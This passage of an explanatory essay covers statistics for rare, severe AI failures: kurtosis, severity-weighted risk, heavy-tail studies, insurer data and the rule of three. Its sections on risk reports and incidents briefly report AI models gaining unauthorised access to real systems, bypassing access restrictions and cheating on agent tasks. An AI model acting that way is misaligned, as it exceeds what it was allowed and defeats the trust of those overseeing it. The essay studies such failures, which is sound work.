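For several of the benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could recover the full score from about ten well-chosen items, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. But a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of appearing among ten, so a shortened test can give nearly the same score as the full one and still be very unlikely to catch a rare failure.

### The kurtosis of a pass/fail score

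An evaluator who knows that variance can mislead might add kurtosis to the report. On a pass/fail test, this adds no information. Count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. The mean is *p*, so a failure lies 1 − *p* from the mean and a pass lies *p* from it. The average fourth power of the distance is

*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ + (1 − *p*)*p*⁴ = *p*(1 − *p*)[1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*)]

The variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing by its square gives

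kurtosis = 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 3

| Failure rate | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 8.1 |
| 5% | 18.1 |
| 1% | 98 |
| 0.1% | 998 |

Anyone can calculate the kurtosis from the failure rate alone. The kurtosis doesn't quite determine the failure rate, because a model that fails 99% of items has the same kurtosis as one that fails 1%. If a developer fixed nine-tenths of a model's rare failures, the kurtosis would rise roughly tenfold.

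Averaging then hides the shape of the individual results. Suppose that each item's result has variance σ² and kurtosis *K*, and that an evaluator adds up *n* independent results. Multiplying out the fourth power of the sum's distance from its mean produces *n* fourth powers, which average *K*σ⁴ each, and 3*n*(*n* − 1) products of two items' squared distances, which average σ⁴ each. Every other term contains some item's distance to the first power and averages zero. The variance of the sum is *n*σ², so

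kurtosis of the sum = (*nK*σ⁴ + 3*n*(*n* − 1)σ⁴)/(*n*²σ⁴) = 3 + (*K* − 3)/*n*

Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so a benchmark score's excess kurtosis is that of a single item divided by the number of items. With a failure rate of 1%, a single item has an excess kurtosis of 95, but the score on a 1,000-item benchmark has an excess kurtosis of 0.095. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh items, the distribution of scores would be close to a bell curve.

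The distribution of average scores approaches a normal distribution for any kind of item with finite kurtosis if the test is long enough, but the length needed depends on the item. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tries, the excess kurtosis is about 100,000, and averaging over 1,000 items reduces it only to about 100. That is still far from normal, but nobody could see it in practice, because each test yields one average score and an evaluator would need hundreds of tests to find even a few that contain the failure.

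### Two hypothetical models

Suppose Model A fails 5% of tasks, and each failure causes 1 unit of harm. Model B fails 1% of tasks with 1 unit of harm each, and another 1 in 100,000 with 10,000 units each. The expected harm per task is 0.05 units for Model A and 0.01 × 1 + 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.11 units for Model B, more than twice as high.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 5% | 1.001% |
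| Standard error of the failure rate on 1,000 tasks | 0.69 points | 0.31 points |
| Kurtosis of the pass/fail results | 18.1 | 97.9 |
| Expected cost per task | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Standard deviation of the cost per task | 0.22 | 31.6 |

On a pass/fail test of 1,000 tasks, model A fails about 50 times and model B about 10. The difference is more than five times its standard error, so an evaluator would conclude with great confidence that B is better. That conclusion is correct about how often the models fail.

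B has the higher kurtosis because it rarely fails, so the higher value is not a sign of grave failures. If B had no grave failures at all, its kurtosis would be 98.0 instead of 97.9.

The standard deviation of the *cost* does show the danger, because B's is about 145 times A's. A pass/fail score leaves this out, but recording costs would not help in most tests either. With 1,000 tasks, there is a 99% chance that B makes no grave failure, in which case its average cost would be about 0.01. A single grave failure would raise that average to about 10, roughly 90 times the true value. An investor has the same problem with a track record that happens not to include the crash. An evaluator would need about 1.1 million tasks to separate the two expected costs by two standard errors.

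The comparison also depends on how much worse the grave failure is. If it did less than 4,000 units of harm, B would have the lower expected harm as well as the lower failure rate. An evaluator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of severity to choose between the two models. Anyone who relies on the failure rate alone is assuming that the grave failures aren't severe enough to change which model is better.

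### What evaluators publish

Yu and colleagues' review suggests that most safety benchmarks would lead a buyer to choose B. Besides the reliance on pass/fail results, they found that 186 of the 210 benchmarks (89%) use fixed data, which makes unexpected kinds of failure hard to find. 198 of the benchmarks include some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but typically as a disclaimer instead of a number.

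Even a scale with more than two grades may not measure harm. The review examines AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, which scores a harmful answer 0, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a refusal 1. The middle grade reflects how clearly the model refused, so help with a petty fraud and help with a weapon can both score 0. The benchmark sorts its topics by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, but its main figure is the share of refusals. Yu and colleagues criticise that figure for having no margin of error.

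One proposed method multiplies failure rates by how often people make each kind of request and by how much each failure costs. By this measure, two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk. In one illustration, a medium-sized platform's estimated annual liability is around $10,000. This kind of figure is suitable for comparing models A and B, but it depends on an assumed distribution of severity, which researchers disagree about.

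Current public rankings still consist mainly of rates:

- Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI security, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.
- Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five tests into one measure of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.
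- Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, an earlier Stanford project, compared 24 models on five benchmarks with between 100 and 58,492 items. Four of the five use harmfulness scores from a language model, which can record more than a pass or a fail.

Gray Swan's differences are large enough to matter to most users, and an agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs is a poor choice however severe the cheating is. Small rates are harder to interpret. An average of 0.8% could mean that Astra cheats occasionally in many scenarios, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The rate also doesn't distinguish a harmless shortcut from one that damages a user's files. Gray Swan does score some grave hazards separately, including resistance to attempts to get help with chemical weapons and with biological weapons. This accounts for severity only crudely, but it prevents good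 behaviour on everyday tasks from offsetting help with a weapon.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety evaluation should measure whether a response makes harm more likely and how severe the harm would be. It then sums up the task as a yes-or-no question about whether the model did "the right thing" with a given input. It also explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to define a pass and a fail precisely, and to count both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. This is good practice for measuring a rate, but if a test combines the two kinds of failure in one figure, a needless refusal counts as much as a dangerous answer.

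A method that multiplies severity by likelihood can still obscure the worst cases when it adds up the results. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users, including inconsistent results. It rates the severity of each flaw from 0 to 1 by the damage to the benchmark's usefulness, not by harm to people. A benchmark's score is the sum of the points it earns for each reduction in severity times likelihood. Completely removing five minor flaws of severity 0.24 each earns 1.2 points, while removing one catastrophic flaw of severity 1 earns only 1.

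### Where developers treat grave failures separately

Developers also publish *system cards*, longer documents that describe a model and the tests its developer ran before release. These do not depend on one average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 separately assesses safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty, the safety of the model's actions as an agent, and alignment (whether the model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend). Readers can therefore see a bad result in one area, but the rate within that area can still hide a rare failure.

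Risk reports go further, because they start from a catastrophe and work backwards to what would have to happen to cause it. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three such scenarios in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August: misalignment in high-stakes settings, risks from automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. The report rates the expected harm from *known* misalignment as low, and describes severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment as very unlikely. It separately addresses whether safeguards would stop a catastrophe if these judgements were wrong.

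This structure avoids the mistake in the two-model example because a good average can't cancel out a catastrophic scenario. The report also lists weaknesses that would affect any test score. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some misalignment may appear only in contexts that testers have not tried.

Such a report can also reveal failures outside the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the contractor chats for eleven months. A benchmark of the filters would have missed this, because it measures how well they work when they are on.

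Reports also describe severe incidents individually. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests with their safeguards deliberately off, and a configuration error had given them access to the internet. Anthropic attributes these cases, and a similar one at AISI, partly to poor security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Readers can learn much more about severity from three detailed cases than from a rate, but they would also need the number of comparable runs to estimate how often such cases occur.

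Outside reviewers have found that the conclusions in risk reports are stronger than their arguments support. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, judged in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section, from an earlier edition, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August edition in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk in that edition from "very low" to "low".

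Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but they write that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

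### How closely this resembles the mistake in finance

A developer would be repeating the investors' mistake exactly if they called a model safe because its results vary little. None of the rankings above does this, and most benchmarks don't publish a spread that could be misread this way. The closest parallel is the growing interest in consistency. Princeton University recommends minimum levels of both consistency and safety before companies deploy an agent, so a consistently harmful agent would still fail. The newest models break rules much less often, though incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Princeton warns that rare, severe failures can still rule out deployment.

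A more common mistake is to treat the failure rate as the risk. In one respect this is worse than relying on volatility. After a fund crashes, its volatility reflects the full size of the loss, so an investor with enough data will eventually see it. But a pass/fail test counts even the gravest failure as one more failed item. If an evaluator gave models A and B a million tasks instead of a thousand, B would probably make about ten grave failures, yet the test results would favor B with even greater statistical confidence.

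For the most severe dangers, developers' risk reports mostly assess particular catastrophes instead of relying on averages. METR's criticism is that developers express more confidence than their evidence supports.

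## Whether the severity of AI failures is heavy-tailed

If the severity of AI failures is heavy-tailed, a larger share of a model's total harm may come from failures worse than any in a test. Two studies from June 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions. Wang reports heavy tails that differ between equally accurate models, while Zhou reports light tails and no reliable difference.

### Two models with the same error rate

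In 1944 the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described a regularity in Californian earthquakes: each additional point of magnitude makes earthquakes rarer by about the same factor. Wang applied their formula to the errors of 21 models on 10,000 factual questions, with severity from 0 to 4 in place of magnitude:

log₁₀(number of errors of severity *m* or more) = *a* − *b* × *m*

The constant *a* reflects how many errors the model makes in total. The slope *b* measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10^*b*, so a lower *b* means a larger share of the errors is severe.

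The main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with Ministral-14B, a smaller model from Mistral. Each is wrong on 58.6% of the questions, but the slope is 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. An extra point of severity therefore makes errors 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Anyone who applied these slopes to the whole scale would expect DeepSeek to make about 25 times as many errors graded 3.5 or more. Wang's counts per million questions, scaled up from about 4,000, look quite different:

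| Grade of the answer | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 587,000 | 586,000 |
| 1.5 or more | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two models each give 17 answers with major errors. Ministral, which supposedly has the lighter tail, makes more errors than the other model at grade 1.5 and above, and also at grade 2.5 and above.

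The slopes are misleading because they describe different parts of the scale. The formula for estimating *b* uses only errors at or above a cutoff:

*b* = 0.434 / (average severity of those errors − cutoff + 0.25)

Wang chose the cutoff for each model separately, wherever the formula fitted best. On the full set of questions, this was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. One slope therefore covers all of a model's errors, and the other covers only the gravest 4%. Applying the formula to the counts with the same cutoff for both models removes most of the difference:

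| Cutoff | Slope, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Slope, Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 |

A gap is visible only at the cutoff of 2.5. It is estimated from about 44 answers from DeepSeek and 73 from Ministral, and is no larger than its standard error.

With a cutoff of 2.5 for every model, Wang still finds 27 pairs whose error rates differ by less than five percentage points but whose slopes have 95% intervals that don't overlap. At a cutoff of 3, only two such pairs remain. A simpler test, which compares the number of errors at grade 3 or above instead of the slopes, shows a significant difference in 58 pairs with similar error rates. If the language models that graded the answers can be trusted, a model's error rate does not determine how many grave errors it makes, though this is a weaker claim than that the tails are heavy.

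### The 85 pairs

Wang also reports a larger headline figure, writing that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models have similar error rates and clearly different slopes "on human-consensus scoring". The human study is too small to support this, because its three raters scored 519 answers from only 15 models, which form 105 pairs.

The raters also saw only about 35 answers per model. With so few, a 95% interval for a slope extends at least a third of the slope's value in each direction. The slopes based on human scores run from 0.72 to 1.27, so even the intervals for the lowest and highest slopes would overlap.

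Elsewhere Wang mentions human scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix given as the source compares two rounds of grading by language models. The slopes reported alongside the human result, 0.655 and 1.122, also exactly match those in the table of language-model grades. The figure with documented data is 31 pairs, which is based on grades from language models. Even that figure depends on how the judges' grades are combined. On the smaller set of questions, four other methods gave between 7 and 58 pairs.

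The human study offers some support for the grading. The three raters agreed well, and ranking the 15 models by slope gave much the same order whether the scores came from humans or language models (rank correlation 0.89).

### How heavy the tails are

Wang fitted five standard distributions to each model's errors. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and an ordinary exponential for four. A pure power law, the standard heavy-tailed distribution, fitted best for none. Wang acknowledges that a heavy tail in the strict sense can't be established with only eight grades above zero. He therefore uses "heavy-tailed" to mean falling more slowly than an exponential on this scale, and counts 17 of the 21 models as heavy-tailed because another distribution fits them better than an exponential does.

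That is weak evidence, because a stretched exponential can fall either more slowly or more quickly than an ordinary one. Judging by the counts, it appears to fall more quickly here. In a heavy tail, each equal step in severity would divide the count by a smaller factor than the last. For DeepSeek, the count is divided by 3.9 from 0.5 to 1.5, by 13.6 from 1.5 to 2.5, and by 22 from 2.5 to 3.5. The factor grows with each step in 17 of the 21 models. The cap at 4 removes anything that would have been more severe, which explains some of this pattern but not most of it.

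The reported trend with model size is no more reliable. Among 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word they produce, larger ones tend to have lower slopes (a rank correlation of −0.56). Wang concludes that larger models make fewer small errors, but that a larger share of their errors are catastrophic fabrications. The correlation reverses with a fixed cutoff, to +0.84 at a cutoff of 1.5 and +0.79 at 0.5.

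Wang explains this by saying that the separately chosen cutoffs pick out the upper tail of the errors, while the fixed ones pick out the bulk. This doesn't fit Seed-OSS-36B and Gemma-2-27B, two of the three largest dense models. They have the lowest slopes of the 14 models, and the cutoff chosen for both was 0.5, the bottom of the scale. Large models also don't make grave errors more often in absolute terms. Two of the smallest, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, make over 50,000 major errors per million questions, compared with about 3,000 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

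Wang fitted slopes to the errors on easy questions and used them to predict how many major errors each model would make on hard ones. The forecast came within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. The average slopes were nearly the same, at 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones, but hard questions produced more errors at every grade of severity. A developer who tested a model only on easy questions would therefore underestimate how many major errors it would make on hard ones, even with the right slope.

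Severe errors may also differ in kind from small ones. Among errors graded between 0.5 and 1, the human raters classified 71% as failures to retrieve a fact and none as inventions. Among those graded 2 or more, they classified 14% as retrieval failures and 39% as inventions. Part of this difference arises because the scale defines its top two grades as fabrication. If the difference is real, counting small errors such as wrong dates won't reveal much about how often a model makes severe ones, such as inventing a court case.

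### Fitting only the extremes

Zhou used *peaks over threshold*, the usual method in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. It ignores ordinary results and works in four steps:

1. Choose a high threshold, such as the score that only 5% of answers exceed.
2. For each answer above it, record the *excess*, the distance between its score and the threshold.
3. Fit a *generalized Pareto distribution* to the excesses.
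4. Repeat with other thresholds and check that the result stays about the same.

The generalized Pareto distribution gives the probability of an excess larger than *y*:

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses, and the shape parameter ξ (xi) sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes an exponential, e^(−*y*/σ). The method works for a wide range of distributions because, above a high enough threshold, their excesses all come close to this one form. The table shows how much the shape matters for an excess ten times as large as σ:

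| ξ | Type of tail | Probability of an excess above 10σ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | stops at 5σ | 0 |
| 0 | exponential | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | power law with tail exponent 2 | 2.8% |
| 1 | power law with tail exponent 1 | 9.1% |

Wang's slope corresponds to σ in this formula, because the earthquake formula assumes an exponential tail, where ξ is always 0. Two models with different slopes would therefore have tails of the same shape on the 0-to-4 scale.

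Zhou gave four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, 30,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether a model continues them offensively. A classifier called Detoxify then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The question was whether ξ separates two models that look the same on the usual measures. Before the main runs, Zhou fixed the conditions for a positive answer:

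- The two models have practically the same average score and the same average over their worst 10% of answers.
- Each has at least 500 answers above the threshold.
- The generalized Pareto distribution fits both.
- Neither estimate of ξ changes much when the threshold moves slightly.
- The estimates differ by more than 0.10, and their 95% intervals don't overlap.

### Three false positives

Each of three mistakes could have produced a publishable result. The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts per test. Zhou added random noise to Qwen2.5-3B's internal representation of its input text. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97, which suggested that the noise made the tail much heavier. But each estimate used only 100 answers. The standard error of ξ estimated from *n* answers is about (1 + ξ)/√*n*, so the difference of 0.28 had a standard error of about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the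 difference shrank to 0.009. The fit test had not rejected any of the pilot results, because a distribution can fit 100 points well and still have the wrong shape.

Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 answers above the threshold from each model, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the top 5%. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many. These requirements are for comparing toxicity, which is common enough that a few thousand prompts produce many toxic answers.

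The second mistake came from the scorer. Detoxify's scores can't exceed 1, yet with the top 5% as the threshold, the four models had estimates of ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. A tail with ξ of 1 or more has no finite mean, which is impossible for a score that stops at 1. The fit test rejected the distribution for three of the four models. When Zhou raised the threshold to the top 1%, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four, went from 1.21 to −1.01, so a tail that had seemed extremely heavy now seemed to have a hard upper limit. Many of the model's worst answers scored just below 1.

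To remove the limit, Zhou converted each score *s* to its *logit*, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which has no upper bound. At the top 1%, the distribution now fitted all four models, with estimates of ξ between −0.18 and 0, which correspond to light tails.

The third mistake would have been to report only the threshold that showed a clear difference between models. On the new scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had intervals that didn't overlap only at the top 3%, where their estimates differed by 0.139. But this result failed the stability condition, because the estimate for Qwen2.5-3B changed by more than the rules allowed when the threshold moved by two percentage points.

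### What the null result is worth

No pair met all the conditions, but the comparison was very limited. Five of the six pairs differed too much in their average or in their worst 10% to show whether ξ adds information about models that otherwise look alike. In the remaining pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates of ξ differ by 0.095, just below the required 0.10, and the intervals overlap.

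Zhou also ran simulations in which the true difference was known. With about 1,500 answers above the threshold, the rules detected a difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time. The real comparison used the top 1% of 30,000 answers, because the fit and stability conditions both held only at that threshold. That left 300 answers, fewer than the 500 that the rules require. Judging by the published intervals, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.25. Zhou reads the result as "no effect detected" on the one available pair, and says that it doesn't prove there is none.

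A second scorer did not settle whether severity is heavy-tailed either. It rated each continuation by how improbable the text was under another language model. The generalized Pareto distribution did not fit any of the results, and some of the highest scores went to web-page code and stray formatting, which are unusual but not harmful.

The study is more convincing as a warning about method. Much of Wang's evidence would not meet the same standards, because the severity scale has a cap, the slopes change with the cutoff, and the chosen tail contains only 100 to 400 errors for most models.

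### What a point of severity is worth

Zhou describes the light tail as the true one, but whether the tail is heavy or light depends on the scale. Most answers receive small scores, for which the logit is almost the same as the logarithm of the score, and taking logarithms turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. Harm could therefore have a heavy tail even when the logit has a light one, if harm grows exponentially with the logit. Neither scale measures harm directly. For example, Detoxify gave scores within 0.003 of one another to a threat in a piece of fiction, a rant about a football club and a quoted argument on a bus or train.

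Wang's scale raises the same question, and here the conversion is simple. Suppose each extra point of severity multiplies the harm by *r*. The number of errors falls by a factor of 10^*b* per point while the harm rises by a factor of *r*, so harm follows a power law with

tail exponent = *b* / log₁₀ *r*

If each point means ten times the harm, log₁₀ *r* is 1 and the slope is itself the tail exponent. The published slopes then imply very different tails:

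| Harm multiplies per point by | Tail exponent, slope 0.655 | Tail exponent, slope 1.122 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.18 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.655 | 1.122 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

A power law has a finite mean only if its exponent is above 1. If harm grows tenfold with each point on the severity scale, the exponent equals the slope. With a slope of 1.122, average harm then settles as an evaluator collects more errors, but with 0.655 it keeps growing as rarer and more severe errors enter the sample. More generally, if each point multiplies harm by *r*, the mean is finite as long as *r* is below 10^*b*, where *b* is the slope. That limit is 4.5 for the lower slope and 13 for the higher one. If harm instead rises by the same amount with each point, both tails are exponential and every moment is finite.

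The contrast between DeepSeek and Ministral is only an illustration, given how their slopes were estimated. The dependence on *r* holds generally, but nobody has measured *r*. The last row of the table uses the ratio from seismology, where each additional point of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. Earthquake energy therefore has a very heavy tail even though magnitudes have an exponential one.

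Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. It describes the levels as "exponential rather than linear", with each several times more serious than the last. An evaluator who averaged the levels as if they were evenly spaced would greatly understate the worst cases. "Several times" is too vague to settle whether the mean is finite, because a factor of three per level and a factor of ten can give opposite answers.

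### The ceiling on harm

One objection to the argument about infinite means is that no failure can do unlimited harm. A company can't lose more than it owns, and the world's wealth and population are finite. If harm has a maximum, its mean is finite, so the argument seems not to apply.

The premise is right, but a finite mean can still be impossible to estimate. Suppose the smallest failure does 1 unit of harm, larger ones follow an exact power law, and anything beyond the ceiling counts as the ceiling. The mean harm per failure is then:

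| Ceiling | Mean, exponent 0.655 | Mean, exponent 1.122 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68 | 6.5 |
| 1 million | 339 | 7.7 |
| 100 million | 1,666 | 8.3 |
| None | not finite | 9.2 |

Raising the ceiling from 10,000 to 100 million increases the mean by about a quarter if the tail exponent is 1.122, but multiplies it by 25 if the exponent is 0.655. The lower exponent means a heavier tail, and an evaluator facing it would have to know the worst possible harm to calculate the average harm.

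More data wouldn't help much. If harm had a ceiling of 100 million units and a test recorded 1,000 failures, then with the exponent of 0.655 the worst failure in the test would typically do about 38,000 units of harm, and failures worse than that would supply 96% of the true mean. With the exponent of 1.122, the corresponding share would be 42%. Most tests of that size would therefore put the average harm far too low, and their results would contain no sign of the ceiling.

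The objection holds when the cap on losses is low enough to matter. An insurer that pays at most $1 million per claim knows the most it can lose on each one, and so does a company that lets an AI agent spend at most $500 per order. If each point on Wang's scale meant ten times the harm, the top grade would be only about 3,000 times as bad as a trivial slip, but that limit comes from the grading rules and doesn't limit what an invented statute could cost a client in court.

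### Weights from air traffic controllers

If the choice of units matters this much, someone who knows the consequences of failure should make it. For *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misread each part of a spoken instruction. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, the team presented the work on 24 October at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

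Eight language models had to extract details from 500 real air traffic control instructions. The aircraft's callsign, the altitude and the runway each had a weight of 1, the heading 0.8, a radio frequency 0.4 and the name of the controller's station 0.2. In an ordinary weighted average, several correct minor details could make up for a wrong altitude. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues used a weighted geometric mean, in which a missed item counts as 0.00001 instead of 0. The score is therefore 10^(−5m), where m is the missed items' share of the total weight.

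In one example, a model gets only the station's name wrong, and the weighted average is 0.92 while the geometric score is 0.39. In another, it mishears 24,000 feet as 25,000. The average is still 0.68, but the geometric score is 0.02.

The score's harshness depends on the chosen constant. A value of 0.001 would have given the altitude error a score of about 0.11. Still, on 200 outputs, the geometric score correlated better with controllers' ratings of acceptability (0.68) than the standard accuracy measure did (0.44).

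A second task asked models to judge *readbacks*, in which a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus performed about the same on the usual measures, with geometric scores of 0.338 and 0.343 on the first task and 79% and 78% accuracy in telling correct readbacks from incorrect ones. But GPT-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 45.9% of the 1,000 cases, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-Plus. Since 300 of the readbacks were correct and couldn't be underrated, GPT-4o-mini underrated about two-thirds of the incorrect ones.

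The ninefold gap is real but less alarming than it sounds. GPT-4o-mini usually underrated errors by only one level out of three. With fuller instructions and examples, its underrating rate fell to 4.9%, the same as Qwen-Plus's rate without them.

This is good evidence that similar accuracy can hide a difference in consequences. It can't show that severity is heavy-tailed, because Chang and colleagues built the readback test with 100 cases of each of ten types. They warn against using the test to estimate how often dangerous errors occur in live traffic. The weights also describe relative importance, so a weight of 1 doesn't mean five times as many expected deaths as a weight of 0.2.

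### What insurers have seen

Insurers measure severity in money, which would settle the question of units if they had enough claims data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, reports that insurers lack this data. According to the paper, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents falls under policies that don't mention AI, so they neither price it nor record it separately.

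One analysis of public sources estimates that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Reported incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years. According to the analysis, the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

The largest losses, however, seem to have grown. In 2022 a typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions. They warn that without more effort to control extreme losses, the distribution "could become heavy-tailed".

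That is a forecast, and nobody has fitted a tail to these losses. We should also expect the largest loss on record to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution of severity stays the same. If that distribution has a tail exponent of 2, quadrupling the number of incidents typically doubles the size of the worst one. The figures also mix sums claimed in lawsuits with losses that courts have confirmed. And Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which benefits if businesses and insurers take those risks seriously.

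Trout and colleagues give a stronger reason to expect heavy tails in insurers' total losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could cause thousands of claims at once. An insurer could then suffer a ruinous loss even if no single failure was severe.

### Incidents on real systems

Developers' incident reports also show many minor failures and a few serious ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them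 much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September.

There were four of those break-ins, the three cases from July and one that the company found later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, the records of what the company's models did in tests and training. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

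A rate of one grave failure per 120 million transcripts would be misleading, because most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for a break-in. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access found three incidents. That is one in 47,000, a rate more than 2,500 times higher. The four incidents also weren't independent, since all of them happened in tests from the same outside partner.

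Four cases are also far too few to estimate the shape of a tail. Anthropic ranks them by judgement, without a common unit of harm. Even with a dollar figure for each, a tail exponent estimated from four independent incidents would have a standard error of about half the estimate.

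## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Many severe failures are so rare that a test records none. Such a test still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and several newer methods try to estimate rates far below that limit.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails at random on a share *p* of uses. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *rule of three* sets that chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

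(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials. Statisticians therefore treat 3/*n* as the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still possible | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
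| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million tests without a failure. If the rate is exactly one in a million, a million uses produce one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. That chance reaches 95% after about three million uses.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thorough the detection methods were. Detection also matters in AI tests, because the limit doubles to 6/*n* if a grader detects only half of a model's failures.

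The limit is also an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. When a side effect is discovered only after a drug goes on sale, regulatory guidance tells companies to classify its frequency by the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

The test queries must be drawn independently from what users ask. Suppose one query in 1,000 always makes a model fail. Asking 10,000 different queries would almost certainly reveal the failure. Asking 100 queries 100 times each also produces 10,000 answers, but would miss it 90% of the time.

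### The failure probability of one query

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Repeated answers to a query help estimate its *per-query failure probability*, the chance that a model asked that query once produces a particular failure.

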